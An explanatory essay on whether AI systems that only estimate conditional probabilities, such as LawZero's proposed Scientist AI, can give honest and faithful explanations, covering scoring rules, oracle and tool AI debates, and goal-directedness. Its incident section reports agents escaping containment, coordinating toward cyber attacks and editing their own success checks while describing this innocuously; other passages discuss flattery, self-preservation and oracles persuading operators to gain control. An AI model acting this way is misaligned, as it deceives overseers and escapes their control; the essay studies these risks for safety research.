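# Can a Model That Estimates Conditional Probabilities Give Honest Explanations for Decision-Making?

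## The question and the terms it uses

A conditional probability is the probability that one statement is true given that another is. Some AI researchers propose building systems that only estimate such probabilities and explain the estimates, leaving every choice to people or to ordinary code that people can inspect. A predictor takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, whereas an agent chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. AI safety researchers disagree about whether that difference would persist in a very capable system, and about how far people could rely on the system's probabilities and explanations when making decisions.

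Take a health ministry that is watching a new respiratory infection. It asks a predictor how likely an epidemic is within six months under each of three policies: changing nothing, vaccinating schoolchildren, or screening travellers at the border. The predictor returns 30%, 12% and 25%. It adds a reason: people who feel well seem to be passing the infection on, and border screening would miss them. (The figures are illustrative.)

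The ministry could doubt this reply in several ways, starting with the numbers. Perhaps the model's own estimate for changing nothing was 15%, but it reported 30% because its training had favoured alarming answers. A report is honest when it equals the model's own estimate and its likely effects have not shaped it, though an honest report can still be wrong.

The model's explanation may also be unfaithful. An explanation is faithful only if it cites what the answer depended on. The model might have arrived at 30% because the infection's name resembles that of an earlier pandemic, and then produced a fluent paragraph about symptomless spread because similar paragraphs often follow such questions in its training text. The 30% might still be a good estimate, but a ministry that designs its vaccination campaign around symptomless spread needs a faithful explanation.

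The last doubt is about what the model was trained to do. If the developers had rewarded it during training each time a client chose vaccination, it could have learned to produce whatever leads clients to vaccinate. It could do this without giving false numbers, because true statements chosen for their effect can also steer a reader.

We can ask three questions about such a model. Does the model report its real probability estimates? Do its explanations show what its answers are based on? Does it have any aim that its answers serve?

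### Conditional probability and updating

The probability of y given x, written P(y | x), is the probability that x and y are both true divided by the probability that x is true. If ministries left policy unchanged in 400 out of 1,000 comparable outbreaks, and 120 of those 400 became epidemics, then P(epidemic | no change) is 120/400, or 0.30. Treating that figure as the effect of *choosing* to change nothing requires a further assumption, because ministries tend to act when an outbreak already looks bad.

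Estimates of this kind should move as evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. Before any field data arrive, let the model assign a probability of 0.20 to the statement that people without symptoms spread the infection. This starting value is the prior. Investigators then trace a cluster of cases to a pupil who never felt ill. Say that such a finding has a 60% chance of turning up if symptomless spread is real and a 10% chance, through faulty tracing, if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence and rescales:

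0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 (symptomless spread, and the finding)

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 (no symptomless spread, and the finding)

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.60

The result, 0.60, is the posterior, and the answer to the ministry's question depends on it. If the chance of an epidemic under an unchanged policy is 40% with symptomless spread and 15% without it, the overall chance is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20 using the prior and 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.30 using the posterior. Symptomless spread is a latent variable, because nobody has observed it directly and the model infers it from the cases it helps to explain. In a calculation this small, anyone can check that the explanation is faithful by removing the tracing evidence and seeing the answer fall from 30% to 20%, but such a check is not so easy with a large neural network.

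The most developed proposal for a predictor applies the same procedure to a vast collection of true-or-false statements in ordinary language. It comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues at and around LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prior over all these statements, updates it on a fixed body of data, and takes the resulting Bayesian posterior as the target. Computing this posterior exactly is infeasible at that scale, so they would train a neural network to approximate it. They call a predictor honest if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A calibrated predictor's 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time. A predictor is non-strategic if its prior, kind of model and data determine its outputs, with no influence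 from any preference about the effects of its answers.

That definition allows two kinds of error. The network may fail to match the posterior because computing power is limited. The posterior itself may also be wrong because there is too little data, the prior is bad, or the class of models cannot represent the truth. If the investigators traced the wrong pupil, the ministry's 30% is honest but misleading.

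### Why a good scoring rule asks for the true estimate

Developers who want a model to report its estimate have to choose carefully how to grade its forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports a probability of 0.30 for an epidemic scores 0.49 if it comes and 0.09 if it does not.

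Suppose the forecaster's own estimate is 0.30 and the report varies. The expected score is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by 0.30 and 0.70. The table compares it with the expected score under a rule that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between report and outcome.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
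| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the absolute difference, the best report is zero, so a forecaster who wanted a good grade would tell the ministry that an epidemic was impossible. The Brier score instead rewards reporting the true estimate. If q is the estimate and r is the report, the expected Brier score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which equals q(1 − q) + (r − q)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

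The algebra treats q as fixed while r varies. This is reasonable for tomorrow's rain, which no forecast affects. It is much less reasonable for the ministry, which may respond to a high figure by vaccinating and so prevent the epidemic. Then q depends on r, and the formula no longer determines which report scores best. The Brier score also depends only on the reported probability and the outcome. Two models that both report 0.30 for the same event receive the same score, even if one gives its real reasons and the other makes them up.

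### From oracle AI to LawZero

Proposals for a machine that only answers questions are older than today's language models. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and they examined ways of controlling one far more intelligent than people. According to LessWrong's summary, these ranged from physical confinement, or "boxing", to working out which questions are safe to ask. The three concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One reason is that even perfect confinement has to let the answers out, and a system with goals and enough skill could use them to persuade its operators to give it more control.

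Bengio and his co-authors describe work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They take up the idea but want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. It has two parts: a world-model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The output is a conditional probability, the chance that an answer is true or that an event happens given a question and its context. A user could ask for a summary of the reasons and then probe each step, much as scientists question one another in peer review. The paper proposes three uses for the system: helping scientists with research, helping them build more capable AI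 safely, and serving as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio and colleagues also recognized the problem that a forecast can affect events, as when a prediction about an election changes the result.

Bengio announced LawZero on 3 June 2025. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional "zeroth law", under which a robot may not harm humanity. Booth (2025) reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* that LawZero had raised nearly $30 million from philanthropic backers, compared with the roughly $200 billion that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before. Fortune (2025) highlighted that LawZero's models would give the probability that a response is correct, whereas current systems give a definite answer. In *Introducing LawZero*, his founding statement, Bengio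 compared the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The system would treat what people say and write as evidence about them, and would try to explain it rather than copy it.

The formal paper, which followed in July 2026, argues that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions and says that it covers neither deliberate misuse nor one-off honest mistakes. Bengio put the underlying hope more boldly when he said "If we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

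### Why the question is pressing now

The behaviour of AI agents has made the question more urgent. When LawZero began, Booth wrote that deceptive behaviour had appeared almost only in contrived experiments, some of which practically invited it. By 11 September 2026, there had been real incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that day, offered hypotheses about the causes.

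Bengio begins with how companies train these systems. In pretraining, a network learns to imitate a large share of everything people have ever digitised. People wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, and the patterns the network reproduces reflect those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the network so that behaviour judged good becomes more likely. They reward it for solving checkable problems using a private "chain of thought", for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of. After training, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio calls such systems goal-seeking, but he uses "seek" and "try" as shorthand for a mechanism, without implying consciousness.

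Several kinds of misbehaviour are then less surprising. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear, so training on their approval produces flattery. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues more generally that training an assistant to please means training it to "care" about the consequences of its own outputs. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps toward almost any goal and common themes in human writing, so reward and imitation may both push a model toward self-preservation. Agents whose goals overlap do better if they communicate and coordinate.

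Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of Bengio's post, connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure may stop being reliable once it becomes the target. The example comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. According to TuttoTech, the agents discovered how to modify files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded, and in their private chains of thought they described this as a way of understanding the system. If that account is right, the example is relevant to explanations as well as goals, because a person who read only the stated reason could have missed what the change would do to the score.

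The incidents are consistent with Bengio's account but do not prove it, and he does not claim that they do. The agents involved had gone through both imitation and reinforcement learning, so their behaviour alone cannot show how much each contributed. In *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he told CBS News that the Hugging Face incident had made him think things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. He said LawZero now aims at shorter-term results, to show that another way of training need not lead almost systematically to reward hacking. He compared current practice to rewarding drivers for arriving sooner and then installing speed detectors, which the drivers learn to locate.

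For the ministry, these concerns are connected. If the model gives an honest figure but an unfaithful explanation, officials can know the right odds and still make the wrong decision. An honest figure can also change the course of an epidemic once officials act on it, even if the model has no aim. A model with an aim could distort both its figures and its explanations to achieve it.

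## What separates a predictor from an agent

To forecast an epidemic, the ministry's predictor also has to forecast what people will do. If airlines lobby against border screening, the 25% figure depends partly on how hard they lobby, and the model cannot estimate that without representing what the airlines want. The case for pure predictors assumes that a system can represent a goal without having that goal itself.

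The argument has two premises. The first is that predicting a goal-seeker requires representing its goals but not sharing them. An epidemiologist can predict where airlines will object without sharing their interest in keeping planes flying. The second is that a system is an agent when it selects its outputs for their effects. A lobbyist picks a figure because of what officials will do when they read it, whereas an epidemiologist who reports what the data support would give the same figure to officials who planned to ignore it. If both premises hold, a system could predict agents without being one. Bengio and colleagues relied on this in their 2025 proposal, writing that someone modelling agents, such as humans, need not be an agent.

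This conclusion is only about whether such a system is possible, not whether training would produce one. Human experience doesn't help much with the training question, because every skilled forecaster of human behaviour so far has been a person with goals.

The second premise suggests testing whether the output changes when its consequences change but the question and evidence stay the same. The test needs care when a forecast affects what it forecasts, since the right answer may then change too.

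### LawZero's three components of agency

In *The Scientist AI* (March 2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero describe agency as a matter of degree and divide it into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

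Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness more precisely as breaking a symmetry, which means the agent prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier is not goal-directed if it learns by log likelihood, a proper scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. But if its developers give one category double weight, it counts as having a preference under this definition.

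Suppose the ministry's developers doubled the weight on epidemics. If the data support a probability of q, the model would then get its best expected score by reporting 2q/(1 + q), so it would report 46% instead of 30%. That figure reflects the developers' preference, but the model would report it whether officials were going to vaccinate, close the border or do nothing, so it is not selecting the figure for its effects. LawZero's definition is therefore wider than the second premise. The difference matters because anyone who knows the weights can undo a fixed skew, while a system with an aim could shift its answers from one question to the next.

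LawZero plans to limit affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that a brilliant system cannot affect the world without affordances, even if it has strong goals, and has no reason to use vast affordances in any particular direction if it lacks goals. Removing one component should therefore reduce the risk substantially. Bengio and colleagues chose to restrict both goals and affordances for redundancy.

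They restrict the system's affordances (the actions open to it) by having it output only probabilities, with one correct probability for each question. But if a question assumes something impossible, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, so no single answer is correct. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and a hidden aim could influence which one the system gives. They would therefore exclude such questions. They also argue that an agent needs a persistent state to keep track of its goals, so their system would start afresh with each query. They concede that a hidden agent might still infer its situation from clues in the question, and they suggest leaving out any mention of the AI.

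The limit on a predictor's affordances is weaker than it sounds, because a minister who trusts a single number from it can close every school in a country. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people act on an oracle's answers and that one could therefore view even an oracle as an agent acting indirectly. A predictor's affordances grow as more people rely on it, even if the system doesn't change. Much of the safety case then depends on the predictor having no goals.

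### Four hard cases

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees. If an electrician connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, it will switch the cooling on when the room is cold and keep it on as the room gets colder. Its output depends on the temperature but not on how that output affects the temperature. The manufacturer chose the rule for its effect, so the manufacturer did the goal-seeking. On LawZero's scale, a thermostat has one small affordance, hardly any intelligence, and a goal only in the sense that the manufacturer built one in.

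A weather model has much larger effects, since harbours close and farmers delay the harvest because of its forecasts. Its equations do not include these effects, so it is not an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar point about the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall with no preference about who is underneath. In their view, a simulator based on those laws shows that prediction without preference is possible. But weather and apples have no goals, so these examples do not test whether a system can represent goals without having them.

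A chess program that only scores positions illustrates the difference between a predictor and an agent. Given a position, it returns White's chance of winning, say 62%. To do this well, it has to account for both players' goals, because the value of an attack depends on how a competent opponent will answer it. But the program doesn't choose moves. Someone playing White to win can pick the move with the highest score, and a parent who wants to lose to a child can pick the one with the lowest, so the goal comes from whoever picks the move. Still, a programmer could turn the scorer into a chess engine with a line or two of code, so its harmlessness depends on the system it is part of.

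The most difficult case is a language model asked to continue an embezzler's diary. The continuation may contain a workable plan for hiding the losses. As a predictor of text, the model does not have the goal of making the embezzlement succeed, and it might continue a nun's diary equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, though instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the surrounding software can easily make it goal-directed.

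However, a model that continues the embezzler's diary writes the next step as well as estimating what it would be. If an earlier page mentions that the auditors are coming on Tuesday, the plan changes to account for the audit, so the text shows the kind of sensitivity to effects that marks an agent. If the model has an email account, it might even send the forged invoice. Producing an agent's likely next action is very close to acting as that agent. LawZero's design tries to avoid this by having the estimator give only a probability, such as an 8% chance that the diarist forges an invoice, which describes the diarist without producing the invoice. The system would still need a separate component to generate text, and the estimator would have to approve what that component does.

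### The tool AI debate

The idea that developers could build highly capable software without agency led to a long argument in the 2010s. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with giving future AI the right goals. He complained that it had neglected AI with no goals at all, which he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the software has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

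Karnofsky distinguished an agent from a tool by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays the calculation in a form the user can understand, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. Programmers can choose the tool version if they can separate the calculation from what follows, and he believed most modern software allowed this. He was less confident about more general AI, though it seemed to him that intelligence inherently involves scoring options before acting on them.

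Karnofsky's tool searches for the best action, so it plans as well as predicts. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute described it as a non-self-modifying planning oracle. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it is a uniquely effective resource that the tool's controller has. The ministry's predictor avoids this problem as long as officials supply the three policies and it only estimates the epidemic risk under each. If another program generates thousands of policies for it to score, the two programs together are searching for plans, as Karnofsky's tool does.

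Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replied that tools would lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human checking takes up half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. The people doing the checking may also lose their skill. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later players mainly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes decided more and more games. Gwern adds that customers want to arrive at their destination, and good advice about the route is only a substitute. A more recent essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, likewise says that the labs are trying to make AI agentic because their users want it.

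This argument about demand gives a good reason to expect predictors to be rare or to end up inside agents, but it does not show that a predictor is already an agent. It also does not count much against using a predictor as a guardrail, since that use assumes other people will build agents.

Gwern's other argument, about intelligence, challenges the distinction more directly. A system that can act can also learn better, because it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. A clinical trial that analyses results as they arrive, for example, can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Even within a single calculation, a neural network's attention mechanism gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Gwern concludes that no hard boundary separates an algorithm from its environment. He also offers a short proof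 that agents can always match or beat tools, since an agent can choose to only communicate. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only performance and leaves out what an agent might do with its extra options.

### Choices made for the sake of accuracy

Even if choosing what to compute is a kind of action, a capable predictor isn't necessarily an agent, because such choices need not aim at changing the world. Suppose the ministry's model gives more weight to school absences than to hospital admissions because this reduced its error on past outbreaks during training. Those outbreaks are over, and the model's choices can't change how they went. The same is true if it selects which stored records to process next. These choices serve accuracy on fixed data, which isn't a goal about the world even if we call it a goal.

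Seeking new data is different. Suppose the developers grade the model on how accurate it will be next month and let it request information. It could improve its accuracy by asking a field team to test 500 pupils, or by getting the schools closed, if case numbers are easier to predict when children stay at home. Bengio and colleagues recognise the danger that an oracle maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable.

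Accuracy becomes a goal about the world when a system chooses outputs to change the facts that will determine its score. What a choice can affect and how the developers reward it matter more than whether the choice takes place inside the computer. Attention, data selection and experiments may therefore carry different risks, even though Gwern is right that all three can be counted as actions.

Karnofsky had already considered data collection. His tool would treat its existing data as fixed and explain what further data would help, and it might have a small set of safe, predetermined ways to fetch more. Fornasiere and colleagues propose a stricter design. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system would average over both without trying to find out which is true. The ministry's model would then keep giving symptomless spread a probability of 60% until somebody decided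 to investigate. Gwern is right that this is a disadvantage, but its size depends on whether people, with the model's help, can choose good experiments themselves.

### Why capable agents need world-models

Gwern argues that a good predictor benefits from agency. Conversely, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictive model of its environment.

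Their proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and chooses from at least two actions, and the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed. From any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. In this setting, a world-model is an approximate table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action.

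The agent receives goals made up of one or more subgoals in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal's depth is its number of subgoals. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal of depth up to n, where n is greater than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed. They make no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training.

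The proof works by offering the agent choices and watching what it does. Imagine a robot with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. It must push 50 times and achieve either of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is low, the second result is the better bet, and when r is high, the first is. A perfect agent switches at r = 15, the median number of openings, and an observer can infer from the switch that the door opens on about 30% of pushes. The information must be somewhere in the agent's policy, the rule that turns situations and goals into actions. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability is at most

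√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 50, and about 0.03 at depth 500.

An agent that only has to get the next state right needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its policy. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

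The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it. The original proof requires the agent to observe everything relevant, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this condition.

A system with a world-model is not necessarily an agent. The theorem derives a table of probabilities from a system that achieves goals, but the table does not rank one state above another. The door's 30% is equally useful for opening it and for keeping it shut. Richens and colleagues themselves describe the passive oracles in some safety proposals as "essentially world models". Engineers also treat the connection between a world-model and an agent as a design choice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments in which AI agents work, and explores both keeping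 the simulator separate from the agent and combining them.

Richens and colleagues also point out that an accurate world-model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further interaction with the environment. This is less comforting, because someone with a very good predictor would only have to add a goal and a way to act to get a capable agent.

### Agency as the best explanation

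So far the test for agency has been about how a system produces its outputs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead called something an intentional system if we can successfully explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, a criterion from a 1971 paper that *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) recounts. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing an AI system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

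On this view, officials would decide whether the model is a predictor or an agent by asking which hypothesis better predicts its figures: that it outputs what the data support, or that it outputs whatever gets clients to vaccinate. The designers' intentions would not settle the question.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The method starts with a causal model that identifies a decision and the outcome it might be aimed at. For each level of success at the goal, it constructs the most random behaviour that would achieve that level. The score is how much better the best of these behaviours predicts the real decisions than a random guess does.

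In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting hypothetical mouse also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50 for the real mouse's moves. A coin flip gives −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that cannot affect the outcome in question.

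A correctly wired thermostat would also score 0.69 for keeping a room at 20 degrees, if we model it as choosing between on and off. The wiring test suggested that a thermostat does not select its outputs for their effects. Neither result is wrong, because this measure captures only how well a goal predicts the thermostat's behaviour.

Comparing a system with random guessing can make an honest predictor look like an agent. If vaccination works well in most outbreaks, an honest model will usually give figures that favour it, so the hypothesis that the model wants people vaccinated will predict those figures better than chance. It would be more useful to compare that hypothesis with the hypothesis that the model reports honestly, in cases where the two predict different figures, such as an infection for which the vaccine does nothing.

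Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and behaviour that fits one description often fits the others. The score therefore depends on which goals the investigator thought to include. With two mice, each responding to what the other might do, the calculation soon becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. This seriously limits the use of a low score as proof of safety. A high score can still be a useful warning, because an investigator who finds that "wants clients to vaccinate" predicts a model's errors has learned something important, even if a narrower description would fit just as well.

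A more practical approach is to look at features that developers control. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a test that scores how far a system functions like an intentional actor on five observable dimensions. It argues that design choices such as lasting memory, depth of planning and freedom to use tools affect the result. This approach is close to LawZero's view of agency as a matter of degree. A ministry could use the test to judge how much scope a system has for pursuing a goal, but not whether the system has a goal.

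Confining a predictor makes it harder to find out whether it has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese, where every behaviour scores zero, even that of a mouse that would run straight to cheese if there were any. They think it may help to first measure what a system can do, then see how much of that ability it applies to a given task. Without a step like this, restricting the actions available to a predictor could lower its score to zero while leaving a goal in place.

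## Reporting what is true rather than what people would say

Even a predictor with no goals may estimate the wrong thing. Language models are pretrained to imitate text, so their probabilities are about which words come next. The ministry wants to know whether a vaccine protects children, but a text predictor estimates what someone writing about the vaccine would say.

The two figures can be far apart. Suppose the evidence gives the vaccine an even chance of protecting children. A health official would say that it does with probability 0.9 if this is true and 0.6 if it is false, because officials like to reassure parents. The chance that the official says so is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. A model completing the official's statement should therefore give the reassuring sentence 75%, although the chance that the vaccine works is only 50%. (These figures, like those in the ministry examples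 below, are illustrative.)

The 75% may be perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what officials write, since three out of four such statements would contain the sentence, but the model may still be miscalibrated about vaccines.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) showed how a model can repeat people's mistakes by imitating their text. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if better imitators also reproduce misconceptions better. Those models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, are long out of date, but the explanation applies to any system that only imitates text.

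A text predictor's answers also depend on what comes before the question. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared factual answers with and without a preceding statement. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, got 79.4% right without one and 22.4% after a false one. Part of this drop may be sensible text prediction, because a document that has just made one false claim is more likely to make another. But accuracy also fell after true statements, and even after the model's own earlier answer, so some of the drop is probably due to distraction.

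### Choosing what to condition on

Users can try to get true and useful text from such a model by carefully choosing the prompt it continues. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach in detail. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a set of cameras will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and then to training data. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs hidden states that represent the world behind the text. The prompt then serves as evidence from which the model infers what sort of world would contain those words and predicts what else that world would contain.

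The ministry could write the start of a document in which an epidemiologist begins studying the infection, then ask the model for the report she files a year later. To write that report, the model has to estimate what she would have found. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. They thought training was more likely to produce a model that really predicts than one that really has a more complicated aim, because prediction is a simple objective.

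A basic limit of the method is that users can only condition on observations. They can specify that an article appears at a respected newspaper's web address, but not that the article is correct. Even the address is an observation that somebody could have faked.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model may predict the output of another AI system without its users realising. Suppose the ministry asks for an outstanding paper on the infection from 2035, and the model predicts that AI systems will write half of all papers by then. If 20% of the AI papers but only 2% of the human ones are outstanding, the chance that an AI wrote this one is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%. If that AI would be deceptive, an accurate predictor will reproduce its deception. This can happen even if the predictor has no goal, and making it more accurate would not help.

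Hubinger and colleagues mainly propose choosing conditions under which the likely author is human. The ministry could ask for a paper from 2015, but it would then get roughly what an epidemiologist could have written that year. A human byline on a paper from 2035 would protect less, since AI systems can write under human names.

Developers have since moved further from plain text prediction by relying heavily on reinforcement learning after the first stage of training. Hubinger and colleagues thought some fine-tuning might be another way of conditioning a predictor, but they were already unsure whether a model trained on human approval would still be well described as a predictor. A carefully chosen prompt gives less assurance if nobody knows whether the model is still predicting text. The Scientist AI is also meant to be a predictor that people can use safely, but it predicts something different,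 so users can ask about the vaccine itself instead of a document about it.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking about the world directly raises a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* in 2021. In its central example, which Hubinger and colleagues recount, a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look exactly as it would with the diamond in place. The model's hidden states could still represent the theft, and the owners want to extract that information.

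The obvious approach is to train the model to answer "Is the diamond there?" by having people judge its answers. The table compares two models that this training might produce. One reports its hidden state, and the other reports what the judges would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Model that reports its hidden state | Model that reports what judges would believe | Answer the judges reward |
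|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hides the theft with a screen | No | Yes | Yes |

If training covers only the first two cases, both models get perfect scores. Adding the third makes the problem worse, because the judges mark the truthful answer as a mistake. More training of this kind can't solve the problem unless the judges can check what happened, and the owners most need the model's help in cases the judges can't check.

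In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Bengio (2025) explained that each variable in an ordinary probabilistic model gets its meaning from examples. If developers have no examples of a hidden cause, they cannot reliably ask about it. He proposes naming every variable with a sentence in ordinary language, so that a model that understands the language can understand questions about things nobody observed.

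### Recording who said what

In Bengio and colleagues' design, a program would turn every source into statements that are definitely true before training, a process they call contextualisation. If someone writes a sentence, the program records a communication act, which states who wrote the sentence, where and when. Their example is the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the society did make the claim. The same method works for greetings and expressions of taste. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but a statement that someone said it can be true.

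The second step is to reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, the outputs of completed computations, and proven statements. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, is a communication act by default. The distinction is sometimes hard to draw. For example, a hospital's case count is a measurement if the program trusts the counting, and otherwise a statement by the hospital. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors and want to use data-quality checks to look for them. They list what contextualisation has to achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

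Recording claims in this way would not be enough, because a model could become very good at predicting who says what without ever estimating whether claims about vaccines are true. The third step therefore makes "x is true" a latent variable whenever someone asserts x. A component called the Explainer proposes possible reasons for each record, which must always include that the claim is true. The predictor then has to assign a probability to the claim being true.

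In the vaccine example, a record of the official calling the vaccine effective raises the probability that it works from 0.50 to 0.45/0.75, or 0.60. If the head of a rival company then says the same thing, and she would admit this with probability 0.5 when it is true and 0.05 when it is false, the probability rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.02), or about 0.94. Her statement is much stronger evidence than the official's because she had a reason to deny it. The model can take this into account only if the record identifies the speaker.

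Users could then ask how likely an official is to say that the vaccine works, or ask in the plain factual form how likely it is to work. Bengio and colleagues argue that the system would lose none of the information an ordinary language model uses, so users could still ask it to predict what people write.

This partly avoids the problem in the table, because no judge has to label the answer to "Is the diamond there?" The answer is inferred because it helps explain the records, and a judge's mistaken statement is one more record to explain. But a similar problem remains, because nothing directly forces the variable named "the vaccine protects children" to stand for what the vaccine does. It might come to stand for "health authorities agree that the vaccine protects children", which would also explain much of what people write.

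### Honesty as closeness to the posterior

A person is honest in the ordinary sense if what they say matches what they believe. Bengio and colleagues instead compare the predictor's answer with the Bayesian posterior, because the posterior has no policy about what to report and no goal that a report could serve.

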